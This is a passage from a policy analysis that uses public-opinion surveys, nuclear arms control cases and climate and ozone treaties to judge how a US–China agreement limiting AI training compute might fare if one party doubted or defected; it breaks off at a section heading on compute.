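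Neither result measures support for a treaty. *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by researchers at the University of Melbourne with the consultancy KPMG, comes closer. It surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including China and the United States, and about three-quarters wanted international laws on AI. They supported unspecified rules in principle, but they might not accept a limit on their own country's companies, or keep accepting it if another country cheated.

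People also have little trust in the countries whose cooperation matters most. In *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China. A government could therefore have public support for an agreement while its voters expected the other side to break it.

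The best survey evidence on what happens after a partner fails to cooperate comes from climate policy. In *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (2014), Dustin Tingley and Michael Tomz surveyed people in the United States and 25 other countries. Few wanted their country to cut its use of fossil fuels only if others did the same. More supported imposing economic sanctions on polluting countries and criticizing them publicly, particularly if those countries were breaking a treaty. This suggests that a formal agreement makes the public more willing to punish a country that defects, but that a defection does not necessarily make people elsewhere want their own country to defect too.

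AI may well differ from pollution, since cutting pollution brings cleaner air at home whatever other countries do, and a neighbour's power stations do not threaten national survival. If voters believed that China had secretly trained a far more capable model, many who now favour a slower pace might want the United States to catch up. A survey could measure this by asking three similar groups about the same compute limit, telling one that China was complying, another that inspectors were unsure, and the third that China had broken the limit.

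Bechtel and Scheve (2013) used a comparable method to study climate treaties in *Mass support for global climate agreements depends on institutional design*. They showed people in France, Germany, Britain and the United States pairs of agreements with randomly varied terms. Support was higher when more countries took part, costs were lower and fairly shared, an independent body monitored compliance, and violators faced a small sanction. A compute agreement with only a few members would start at a disadvantage because of its low participation, as it did among the students in Amsterdam.

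## The arms control record: what happened when a party left

Governments have made and abandoned real limits on weapons, with far more at stake than the few euros that players risk in laboratory games. Six cases are the most useful for judging a partner whose commitment is in doubt. In four of them, the United States failed to ratify the agreement or withdrew from it, so China has as much reason to study them as the United States does.

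| Agreement | Source of the doubt | Warning | The other side's response | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALT II, 1979 | US Senate never ratified it | Six months | Moscow kept most of the limits | Main caps, for seven years |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Washington wanted missile defences | Six months | Russia dropped one treaty and signed another | Cuts and inspections under START I |
| NPT (North Korea) | Plutonium missing from its declaration | One day | Talks, then sanctions | The NPT for everyone else |
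| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Hostility in Congress | None in law | Iran complied for a year, then exceeded the limits in stages | Some inspections, until June 2025 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | A banned Russian missile | Six months | Russia denied the charge and left too | An unverified Russian moratorium |
| New START, 2010 | Russia's suspension in 2023 | Three years | Washington stopped sharing data | Caps, until February 2026 |

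### Limits without a treaty in force

SALT II capped the missile launchers and heavy bombers of the United States and the Soviet Union. President Carter asked the Senate to shelve it in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had campaigned against the treaty, but in 1982 he promised not to undercut it as long as Moscow showed equal restraint. In 1985 he ordered the navy to dismantle a missile submarine because a new one would have taken the United States over a limit. The Soviet Union stopped at 818 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, two below the cap, but it never made the overall reduction that ratification would have required. Reagan accused Moscow of violations and renounced the limits in May 1986, and the United States exceeded one of them that November.

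The United States and the Soviet Union had not promised much in SALT II. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) points out that the treaty allowed land-based missiles with multiple warheads to increase by 40 per cent between 1979 and 1985, and total nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. Each side could also count the other's launchers by satellite, so neither needed to trust the other very much.

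New START limited the United States and Russia each to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation but promised to respect the caps, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026). He said Russia could not admit American inspectors while the United States and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped sending the data the treaty required, and the United States then withheld its own. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that both governments said publicly they were still observing the limits. By January 2025 the US State Department thought Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead cap for part of 2024, but it could no longer be sure.

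The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Its terms allowed only one extension, which the two governments had used in 2021. Putin offered to keep the caps for another year if Washington did the same, but Trump did not take up the offer because he wanted a treaty that included China. The day after the expiry, the Kremlin said that American and Russian negotiators had agreed on the need to start new talks quickly. Asked about a reported plan to observe the limits informally for six months, its spokesman said it was "hard to imagine any informal extension in this sphere", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). Yet Russia had already spent three years observing the caps while its participation was suspended.

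Little has replaced the treaty. In August the Russian newspaper Kommersant reported that Washington still wanted a "better" agreement that included China, and cited a source who saw no point in further Russian proposals. Trump, Xi and Putin discussed nuclear arms in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised dialogue and repeated the Reagan-era formula that a nuclear war cannot be won, but they did not agree on any limits. They also set no timetable, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge*. China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia have more than 5,000 each. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* reports that China still expects both countries to make large cuts before it accepts any cap.

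### Two American withdrawals

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty restricted defences against long-range missiles, so that neither superpower could hope to strike first and then shoot down the missiles fired in return. It survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government denied the breach for years, admitted it in 1989 and tore the radar down. The treaty ended because George W. Bush wanted defences against what he called rogue states. He gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, without accusing Russia of cheating.

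Putin called the American decision to withdraw a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. In May 2002 he and Bush signed a treaty to cut deployed warheads by about two-thirds. In June, the day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, which would have banned land-based missiles with multiple warheads but had never come into force. START I, the 1991 treaty that cut both arsenals, stayed in force with its inspections until 2009.

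Russia could stay calm because a few dozen American interceptors could not stop an arsenal of thousands of warheads. The longer-term effects were worse. In 2018 Putin presented a new generation of weapons designed to get past missile defences and called them Russia's answer to the American withdrawal. He may have wanted those weapons anyway, so we can't tell from the ABM case how much harm the withdrawal itself did.

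The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 of them, and inspections ended on schedule in 2001. According to the United States, Russia began testing a prohibited cruise missile in 2008. The United States made the charge public in 2014 and withdrew in 2019. The eleven years between the first alleged test and the withdrawal support NIPP's complaint that the United States is slow to act on violations. Diplomacy caused part of the delay, but intelligence agencies also needed time to establish what the missile could do, and for years NATO saw more to lose than to gain by ending the treaty.

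American officials said the United States was leaving both because of the violation and because China, which had never joined, was free to build hundreds of missiles of the banned type. Sixteen days after the treaty ended, the United States tested a missile that its terms would have prohibited. Russia offered not to deploy such missiles unless the United States did, but NATO rejected the offer because it believed Russia had already deployed them. Russia dropped its moratorium on deploying them in August 2025.

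### North Korea's two exits

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not let inspectors in until 1992. The inspectors soon found that it had probably made more plutonium than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, North Korea gave notice of withdrawal in March 1993, then suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. Under a 1994 agreement, North Korea froze its plutonium plants at Yongbyon in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors.

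Inspectors watched the frozen plants for eight years. In late 2002 American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium elsewhere, and the fuel shipments stopped. North Korea expelled the inspectors and in January 2003 announced that it would leave the NPT the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. Finke notes that many governments still do not recognise this withdrawal. The dispute over the withdrawal made no practical difference to the weapons programme, and North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006.

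The freeze achieved more than the outcome suggests. It kept about 8,000 spent fuel rods, with enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs, under seal for most of a decade. But inspectors at Yongbyon could not see what was happening elsewhere, just as inspectors under a compute agreement could not see what was happening in undeclared data centres. North Korea had also learned in 1993 that giving notice of withdrawal could win concessions.

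### Iran before and after the American exit

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. It was a political agreement with no withdrawal clause, and the US Senate never voted to approve it. President Trump withdrew the United States from it on 8 May 2018, while International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspectors were reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits.

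The table lists IAEA figures for Iran's uranium alongside American estimates of its "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, whether openly or in secret. Building a usable weapon would take longer.

| | May 2018 | June 2025, before the strikes | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enriched uranium | about 124 kg (limit 203 kg) | about 9,900 kg | unknown |
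| Highest enrichment | 3.67% (the limit) | 60% | unknown |
| Uranium enriched to 60% | none | about 440 kg | unknown |
| Breakout time | about 12 months | two weeks or less | unknown |

Before the deal, American officials estimated the breakout time at two or three months. By 2025 it was therefore much shorter than before the deal, although Iran might have expanded its programme faster without one. A bomb needs uranium enriched to about 90 per cent, and enriching it to 60 per cent is most of the work. By the IAEA's yardstick, 440 kilograms at 60 per cent would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

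Iran stayed within the deal's limits for more than a year after the American exit, while European governments tried to save the trade it had been promised. It passed the stockpile limit in July 2019 and began enriching to 60 per cent in April 2021, almost three years after the exit. Each step was public and, at least at first, reversible, because Iran wanted the sanctions to have consequences but also wanted to leave room for a return to the deal.

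The inspectors could measure this expansion but had no power to stop it. In their reports, they first confirmed that the United States had not left in response to Iranian cheating, then recorded each time Iran exceeded a limit. In February 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access it had granted under the deal, and the agency lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making. It could still visit the enrichment plants because Iran remained in the NPT. On 12 June 2025 the agency's board found that Iran had broken its NPT obligations by failing for years to explain nuclear material at undeclared sites.

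Israel attacked the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. The IAEA stopped its work when the attacks began and withdrew its inspectors at the end of the month, according to its November 2026 report, as published by the Iranian news site Tabnak. Iran suspended cooperation by law on 2 July. It agreed to new inspection procedures in Cairo in September and cancelled them in November. Since then the agency has visited the Bushehr power station but none of the bombed sites. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that access was "Iran's legal obligation", as Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports.

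Iran declared a new enrichment site at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day. The attack prevented the visit, and Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) reports that the agency still does not know the plant's exact location or whether it holds nuclear material. The agency also says it cannot rule out that Iran has diverted uranium from peaceful use (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). The agency's uncertainty is not evidence of diversion, but other governments have to guess, and one that fears the worst may attack again.

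### Doubt did not prevent agreement, and verification did not save it

States have made agreements with partners they had strong reasons to doubt. In March 2015, four months before the Iran deal, 47 Republican senators warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". Iran agreed to the deal anyway. Washington and Moscow negotiated most of their treaties while each suspected the other of cheating. Vaynman argues in *Enemies in Agreement* that political upheaval can help adversaries reach agreements. The INF Treaty, which followed Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power, is at least compatible with that argument.

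Doubt about whether the deal would last affected what the parties were willing to give. Iran kept its centrifuges, many of them in storage under seal, so it could restart them. The United States suspended many of its sanctions instead of repealing them. These hedges made the deal possible but also easy to undo.

Having seen a partner leave an agreement may hinder negotiations more than merely doubting that it will stay. When American and Iranian diplomats tried to revive the nuclear deal in 2021 and 2022, Iran asked for a guarantee that no future US president would withdraw again. President Biden could not give one. Other disputes also contributed to the failure of the talks, but uncertainty about the American commitment clearly hindered an agreement that both governments said they wanted.

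These cases give weaker support to the claim that good verification is enough. The clearest counterexample is Iran, where the best inspection system of the six cases confirmed compliance and the United States left anyway. In North Korea, inspectors exposed a false declaration within months, which started a crisis that ended in withdrawal. The United States detected the Russian cruise missile without inspectors but never persuaded Russia to give it up. Krasnoyarsk is the only clear success, and it took six years and a change of Soviet leadership.

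New START shows that limits can also hold for a time after inspections stop. Each side could still count the other's silos and submarines by satellite, and neither could have gained much from a few dozen extra warheads.

In the six cases, the other side usually waited, matched the step or looked for a substitute. None of the cases looks much like the simplest repeated games, in which defection sets off an immediate and permanent race. The other side could be patient because nothing decisive was likely to happen within a year, and this patience left room for diplomacy.

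### Do states keep only easy promises?

International lawyers often say that states keep most of their treaty commitments. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) build a theory on a cautious version of this claim. They concede that nobody can measure the general rate of compliance. Iraq, they point out, would be hard to score because it respected the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia but invaded Iran and Kuwait. They treat a tendency to comply as an assumption that is useful for designing treaties, much as the opposite assumption is useful in game theory.

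Chayes and Chayes give practical reasons for assuming that states tend to comply with treaties. Governments cannot constantly reassess whether every treaty serves their interests, so officials follow the rule unless somebody makes a strong case for breaking it. A state also helps to write the treaties it signs, and may change its view of its own interests while negotiating. Chayes and Chayes think breaches often result from ambiguous text, weak administration or changed circumstances, and seldom from a calculated decision to cheat. They favour clearer rules, technical help and more openness over sanctions, which they consider expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect.

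Downs and colleagues reply that high compliance may only show that states promise little. They compare this to a school orchestra that loses most of its rehearsals but plays as cleanly as before because it has switched to easier music. They judge a treaty by its depth, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent holds if each violation brings two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot support a cut of more than about 37 per cent.

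Most American arms agreements since 1945 look shallow by this standard. START I and the INF Treaty were deeper, and START I cut delivery vehicles by about 30 per cent and warheads by about 40 per cent. But Downs and colleagues doubt that either treaty is a fair test, because the Soviet political system that would have kept building the weapons was disappearing.

They also cite cheating under the Washington Naval Treaty, but some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* weighed about 36,000 tons against a limit of 33,000, but the navy relied on a clause that allowed 3,000 extra tons for protection. The Japanese battleship *Yamato* was 95 per cent heavier than announced, but Japan laid it down only after the treaty had lapsed. Japan's cruiser *Atago* and Italy's cruiser *Gorizia* are better examples, because each exceeded its declared size by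 a fifth and no ambiguity in the treaty explains the excess.

The six cases favour Downs and colleagues on deliberate cheating. Unclear treaty text was not why Moscow built a radar in a prohibited place or why North Korea hid plutonium. Chayes and Chayes are more convincing on sanctions, since those imposed after North Korea's first bomb test did not make it give up the bomb. Their account also fits the small failures that a compute agreement would produce in large numbers, such as late declarations and miscounted chips. Neither account helps much to explain the American exits from the ABM Treaty and the Iran deal, since both theories mainly concern breaches by states that stay in. A study that counted only secret violations could rate the United States as fully compliant in both cases.

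For compute, the harder problem is depth, meaning how much an agreement requires states to change what they would otherwise do. If states complied perfectly with a ceiling that no developer planned to exceed, that would not show whether they would also comply with a ceiling that stopped a training run their companies wanted.

### The agreements that nobody made

All this evidence comes from signed agreements, and states do not choose at random which agreements to sign. Suppose a limit would help both sides in 100 rivalries, but governments sign only in the 20 where they are most confident. If 18 of those agreements last, the recorded success rate is 90 per cent. If only 40 per cent of the other 80 would have lasted, the average across all 100 would be 50 per cent, and a negotiator with a doubtful partner should expect a 40 per cent chance of success.

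Abandoned proposals are hard to find because governments rarely publish the offers they decided not to make. Coe and Vaynman stress how common such failures must be. States spent about 2.2 per cent of the world's output on their armed forces in 2016, and most of that spending was not limited by any agreement. The six cases here are each well known because something went wrong, so they also leave out treaties that lasted quietly.

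Coe and Vaynman compare failed and successful negotiations between the United States and the Soviet Union. An American proposal in the 1960s to freeze strategic missiles failed, while the SALT I talks succeeded once each side could monitor launchers with its own satellites. The first round of INF talks failed, and the second succeeded after both sides came to see inspections as less of a threat to their security. In both pairs, the talks succeeded when the two sides could check compliance at an acceptable risk. So verification may determine whether rivals sign an agreement, even though it cannot keep them from leaving. Two pairs from one rivalry are weak support for a general rule, but they are better evidence than a list of treaties that succeeded.

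### What carries over to compute

Agreements that limit countable objects are a partial model for limiting AI compute. Coe and Vaynman expect warships to be easier to limit than cyber weapons because warships are large and distinctive. Large data centres are nearly as conspicuous, but the same chips can run both permitted and forbidden computations. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that agreements are hardest to design when a technology's military and civilian uses are difficult to tell apart and the technology is used throughout the economy. AI chips meet both conditions.

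The tolerance for small violations in nuclear arms control may not carry over to a compute agreement at all. Coe and Vaynman observe that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs matter less to a state that already has many. For this reason, Washington and Moscow could accept uncertainty about each other's totals. A compute agreement could tolerate small violations in the same way if AI capability grew steadily with the number of chips. But if one prohibited run could give its owner a decisive lead, the agreement would be more like a limit of zero weapons, where even one violation matters.

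Rearmament was slow in the nuclear cases. North Korea conducted its first test 45 months after withdrawing, and Iran reached 60 per cent enrichment 35 months after the American exit. Finke puts the time needed to build a large data centre at 4 to 12 months, and a state that already has one can start a prohibited run on the day it leaves. A government that responded to a compute defection as slowly as Washington responded to the Russian missile would probably act years too late.

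Governments own missiles, but companies own most AI chips. Inspecting civilian firms in a country with a free press exposes fewer state secrets, so Coe and Vaynman's reasoning suggests that the transparency–security trade-off would be milder for American data centres than for missile bases. It would also be milder for Chinese data centres, but less so, because the Chinese state conceals more. But private ownership also makes limits harder to carry out. A government can scrap a submarine by giving an order, whereas to cap training runs it has to police firms that can lobby, sue or move abroad.

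Those firms would resist because compute earns them money. A binding cap on training would cost AI companies revenue every year, whereas no shareholder lost income when Reagan gave up a submarine. The companies' losses would give the next president a reason to withdraw. Commercial value can also keep a party in an agreement, if membership gives it something it wants to keep. The Iran deal was meant to work that way, but it failed because the United States could cancel the reward by itself. European companies left Iran rather than risk American penalties, even though their own governments wanted them to stay. Chip access that depends on a single supplier's export licence would have the same weakness.

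China was not a party to the INF Treaty or New START, and Washington's wish to limit China's forces helped to end both. In AI, by contrast, China is one of the two leading powers and could sign an agreement with the United States. For some years, no country outside that agreement would be able to undermine it by building up its own capacity, as China did with the two treaties.

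## The climate and ozone record: what happened when a major emitter stayed out or left

The United States has refused to join one major climate agreement and has left another twice, and neither agreement collapsed. The climate record therefore shows how a large group of states responds when an important member is missing, which the nuclear treaties could not show because most of them had only two sides. In the ozone agreements, by contrast, nearly all the important states joined and stayed.

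| | Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Paris Agreement, 2015 | Montreal Protocol, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits | Negotiated targets for industrial countries | Pledges that each state chooses | Negotiated phase-outs, with more time for poorer states |
| Needed for entry into force | 55 states, with 55% of industrial countries' CO2 | 55 states, with 55% of world emissions | 11 states, with two-thirds of world consumption |
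| Trade measures against outsiders | None | None | Bans on the controlled chemicals and some products |
| Notice of withdrawal | One year, after three years in force | One year, after three years in force | One year, after four years of limits |
| Major state outside | United States, later Canada | United States, twice | None for long |

### Kyoto: paying for the last ratification

The Kyoto Protocol set emission targets for industrial countries for 2008–2012. The US target was 7 per cent below its 1990 emissions, while China and other developing countries had no targets. America's partners had plenty of warning that it might not join. Five months before the final negotiations, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 to oppose any agreement that exempted the large developing countries or seriously harmed the American economy. President Clinton's administration signed the protocol anyway but never sent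 it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001.

Under the entry rule, the other countries still had to account for 55 per cent of the industrial countries' 1990 carbon dioxide emissions. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent, so the rest could reach at most 63.9 per cent. Russia had produced 17.4 per cent, and without it they could reach only 46.5 per cent.

Russia won generous terms for joining the Kyoto Protocol. Its target was to stay at the 1990 level, and its emissions had fallen by about a third after the Soviet collapse, so it didn't have to cut anything and expected to have spare permits to sell. In 2001 the other parties nearly doubled the credit it could claim for its forests, from 17.6 to 33 million tonnes of carbon a year. In May 2004 the European Union agreed terms for Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, and President Putin said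 the same day that Russia would speed up its ratification of Kyoto. The protocol entered into force in February 2005, more than seven years after the negotiations ended.

Canada's exit exposed a different weakness: the protocol punished a party for missing its target but not for leaving. Canada had promised to cut its emissions to 6 per cent below the 1990 level, but its emissions were roughly a sixth above that level. A country that missed its target had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus another 30 per cent of it. Canada chose to leave instead. It gave notice in December 2011 and was out a year later, about two weeks before the first period ended, so it never faced the penalty.

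Igor Shishlov and colleagues later found that all 36 countries that stayed with their targets to the end of the first period had complied, though nine did so only by buying credits. Much of the total reduction came from the economic collapse in eastern Europe. Japan and Russia then refused targets for a second period. Japan complained that the United States and China, the two largest emitters, still had none.

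### Paris: two exits and a return

The Paris Agreement dropped binding emission targets. Each state writes its own pledge and reports on its progress. *The structure of the climate debate* (2016) points out that the compliance mechanism is explicitly "non-punitive" and that a state can withdraw without sanction. These terms attracted members quickly, and the agreement entered into force in less than eleven months.

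Donald Trump announced the first American exit from the Paris Agreement in June 2017. No party could give notice in the agreement's first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice, so the United States left on 4 November 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. 21st Century Chronicle dates its return to 19 February 2021, after a formal absence of 107 days. Climate Strategies' *Assessing the US retreat from the Paris Agreement*, written before the outcome was known, argued that the delay weakened the signal to other countries, whereas Bush's rejection of Kyoto had taken effect at once.

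The delay kept the United States in the agreement for most of Trump's first term, but it did much less to keep the country working toward its pledge. On the day he announced the withdrawal, Trump said the government would stop carrying out the pledge, and nothing in the agreement prevented that.

The second US exit from the Paris Agreement was faster because the three-year bar on giving notice had expired. Trump announced the withdrawal on his first day back in office and sent notice a week later, and the United States left on 27 January 2026, according to E&E News' *So long, Paris* (2026).

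In January 2026 the White House ordered withdrawal from 66 international bodies, including the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty on which both Kyoto and Paris rest. The convention requires an annual inventory of emissions but no emission cuts. *Trump moves to pull US out of bedrock global climate treaty* (Freedman, Nilsen and Waldenberg, 2026) reports that the administration had already failed to submit its inventory, and describes a president's power to leave the treaty unilaterally as a legal grey area. The United Nations' depositary notice, *United States of America* (2026), records that the US gave notice of its withdrawal on 27 February 2026, effective a year later.

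Leaving the convention may make the Paris exit hard to reverse. Under the convention's terms, a state that leaves it also leaves its protocols, as Carbon Brief's *Q&A* explains. Presidents Obama and Biden relied on the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention to join and rejoin Paris without a new vote, according to Associated Press' *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Lawyers disagree about whether a future president could use that approval again. A House delegation called for renewed cooperation at the November 2026 climate summit in Türkiye, but the visit did not change the country's status, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026).

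### Who stayed, and how hard they tried

No other member followed the United States out. The only other countries outside the Paris Agreement are Iran, Libya and Yemen, according to the Center for American Progress, and none of them had ever joined. But a state can stay in an agreement like Paris with almost no burden, so broad membership is weak evidence on whether the American exits reduced anyone's effort.

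The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) adds up national pledges each year and projects the warming they would allow. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) put that warming at 2.3–2.5°C by 2100 and calculated that the American exit would cancel 0.1°C of the improvement since the previous year. The Independent's *UN report* adds that the rest of the world would have to cut another 2 billion tonnes a year, about 3.5 per cent of world emissions, to compensate. The projection rose to 2.6°C in the 2026 edition because of the exit and because UNEP had revised its figures for past emissions.

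These calculations remove the American pledge and leave everybody else's unchanged, so they measure only the direct effect. Anne Olhoff, the lead author of the 2026 edition, puts the effect of the American policy change at about 0.1°C by the end of the century. Naharnet's *US is a big reason for world losing ground* (2026) also quotes Johan Rockström of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, who thinks the true effect is larger because other countries also do less. He may be right, but UNEP's figures don't include that indirect effect.

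Sælen, Hovi and colleagues modeled that indirect effect in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement*, using 162 actors, with the EU counted as one. Every five years each actor makes a pledge based on its initial willingness to cut emissions and on what the others have promised and delivered, discounting promises from countries with a poor record. In one scenario the United States never leaves, in another its cuts begin four years late, and in a third, ten years late, after two consecutive Trump terms.

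Sælen and colleagues ran just over a million combinations of assumptions. Even when countries could not weaken their pledges, only 0.64 per cent of the runs without an American exit kept emissions within a budget for 2°C. One term of absence reduced that share to 0.33 per cent, and two terms reduced it to 0.12 per cent. These shares are not probabilities, because nobody knows which assumptions are realistic. Under optimistic assumptions, from about 2040 the exit reduced other countries' efforts by more than it reduced American effort. With every assumption at its midpoint, the exit hardly mattered because the Paris process failed even without it.

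The result depends on how strongly countries respond to one another. A simpler calculation, which is an illustration and not part of their paper, shows why. Suppose each country makes an effort *a* on its own account and adds *r* for each unit of average effort it sees from the others. If everybody takes part, each makes an effort of *a*/(1 − *r*). If a party that accounts for a share *s* of what the others see stops altogether, their effort falls by the fraction

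*rs* / (1 − *r* + *rs*)

| Responsiveness (*r*) | Fall in others' effort if the leaver is a tenth of what they see | Fall if the leaver is the only partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 9% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 47% | 90% |

The United States produces about a tenth of world emissions, but in a two-party compute agreement with China it would be the only other party. Its departure would therefore be very damaging even if China responded only moderately to what the United States did.

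Sælen and colleagues assume that countries never do less when others do more, which makes climate policy an assurance game in their model. Many economists would expect countries to do less, in which case the remaining countries would do more after an exit. Urpelainen and Van de Graaf, in *United States non-cooperation and the Paris agreement*, expected little response either way, because domestic politics drives national pledges. They also predicted that American emissions were unlikely to rise without new federal policy. That prediction held in Trump's first term but not in the first year of his second. American emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, about 70 per cent of the total increase among countries whose emissions grew (Los Angeles Times, *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground*, 2026).

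So far, the behavior of other governments fits the view of Urpelainen and Van de Graaf better. They continued their climate policies after the first American exit. Asia Times reports that in July 2025, after Trump had announced the second, China and the European Union jointly promised to strengthen their targets. But Mail & Guardian's *Off target* (2025) reports that by September 2025 only 60 countries had submitted or announced new targets for 2035, and no member of the G20 group of large economies had strengthened its target for 2030. Governments had been late with pledges before, so the American exit may not be the reason.

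The response was weak partly because very few pledges depend on what other countries do, so an American exit released no other country from its promise. *Improving International Climate Policy via Mutually Conditional Binding Commitments* (2023) regards this lack of conditions as a defect, because it lets large polluters free-ride. Cheaper renewable energy and other countries' policies were also offsetting the American retreat, according to 2025 findings from UNEP and the research firm Rhodium reported in Semafor's *Trump's long-term impact on global warming limited, reports suggest* (2025).

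After the first American exit, other governments' pledges made up for the missing American contribution to climate finance. In 2014 governments pledged about $10 billion to the Green Climate Fund, which helps poorer countries, including $3 billion from the United States. The United States paid only a third of its pledge before Trump stopped the payments. At the next round, in 2019, other governments pledged about $10 billion without any American contribution. The United States is now leaving the fund, and many European governments have since cut their aid budgets, so the others may not fill the gap a second time.

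### Montreal: few outsiders and costly isolation

The Montreal Protocol controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, especially the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam. It began in 1989 with a plan to halve CFC consumption in rich countries. The parties later agreed to end CFC consumption.

From 1990 members could not import CFCs from a state outside the treaty, and from 1993 they could not export to one. They also banned imports of products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty also provided for a ban on goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards cleaned with a CFC solvent. The parties studied that ban and dropped it as impractical, because the finished product carried no trace of how it was made. A state outside the treaty was exempt from the trade bans if it could prove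 that it kept to the treaty's limits.

Poorer states had ten extra years to comply, and a fund paid their additional costs. The fund's first three-year budget, agreed in 1990, was $160 million. It could grow by up to $80 million if more large countries joined, which in practice meant China and India. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had ratified the protocol.

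Members have still broken the rules. Russia announced in 1995 that it could not meet the deadline for ending CFC production. The other parties restricted its exports but also raised money to close its factories, and Russia stopped producing CFCs at the end of 2000.

In a later, secret violation, emissions of CFC-11 rose after 2012, when they should have been falling. Researchers reported the rise in 2018 from atmospheric measurements, and a year later traced much of it to eastern China, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Chinese authorities raided illegal factories, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could tolerate the several years that passed between the first violations and the response. Outsiders detected the violations without entering China because CFCs mix into air that anyone can sample, but an illegal training run leaves no such trace.

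### Better design or an easier problem

The Montreal Protocol may have succeeded because of its design. It had trade bans and a fund, while Kyoto had no penalties for outsiders and no comparable payments. Another possible explanation is that the rich countries wanted to stop using CFCs anyway.

There is a strong case that the United States acted out of self-interest. Its Environmental Protection Agency estimated in the late 1980s that the Montreal Protocol's limits would cost the country $21 billion and bring $3,575 billion in benefits, mainly by preventing deaths from skin cancer. If the United States had imposed the limits alone, the benefits would still have been $1,373 billion, about 65 times the cost. Cass Sunstein compared these figures with an estimate by William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer that Kyoto would cost the United States $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. The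 ozone figures count deaths far into the next century and could be wrong by a large factor, but not by enough to close such a gap.

Countries and companies also seem to have acted in their own interest before the Montreal Protocol limited CFCs. The United States banned most CFC aerosols in 1978, when no agreement required it. DuPont, the largest producer, supported international limits in 1986 and expected to sell the substitutes. James Murdoch and Todd Sandler found that countries' cuts between 1986 and 1989, before the treaty's limits had much effect, were consistent with each acting in its own interest.

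Self-interest explains much less about who joined later, because the treaty itself changed the choice for some countries. China and India used few CFCs per person but planned to make many more refrigerators, and they held out until there was a fund. South Korea exported products that the trade bans threatened, and it joined in 1992.

All three treaties had an entry-into-force rule based on the size of the participants, so the rule explains little of the difference between them. It gave Russia bargaining power over Kyoto, but the states with the most weight under Montreal's rule already wanted that treaty to take effect.

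A 2016 amendment to the Montreal Protocol offers a better test because it applied the ozone treaty's design to a climate problem. It limits hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs and do not harm the ozone layer but trap heat. From 2033, it will restrict trade in these chemicals with countries that have not joined. The US Senate, which had never voted on ratifying Kyoto, approved the amendment in 2022 by 69 to 27. Trade bans may therefore work on climate too. But American manufacturers had substitutes ready and wanted access to foreign markets, so the economics were also easier than Kyoto's. The amendment shows that the treaty's design and favorable economics work well together, but not that the design would be enough alone.

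Carbon dioxide lacks the second advantage, and trade measures against it are harder to target. Almost every product involves some emissions, so a ban on trade in such goods would stop most trade. In 2026 the European Union instead began applying a border charge to a short list of goods, including steel, cement and aluminium. The charge depends on the emissions from making each product, not on whether the exporting country belongs to the Paris Agreement, so it gives a state no direct reason to stay in the agreement.

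### What carries over to compute

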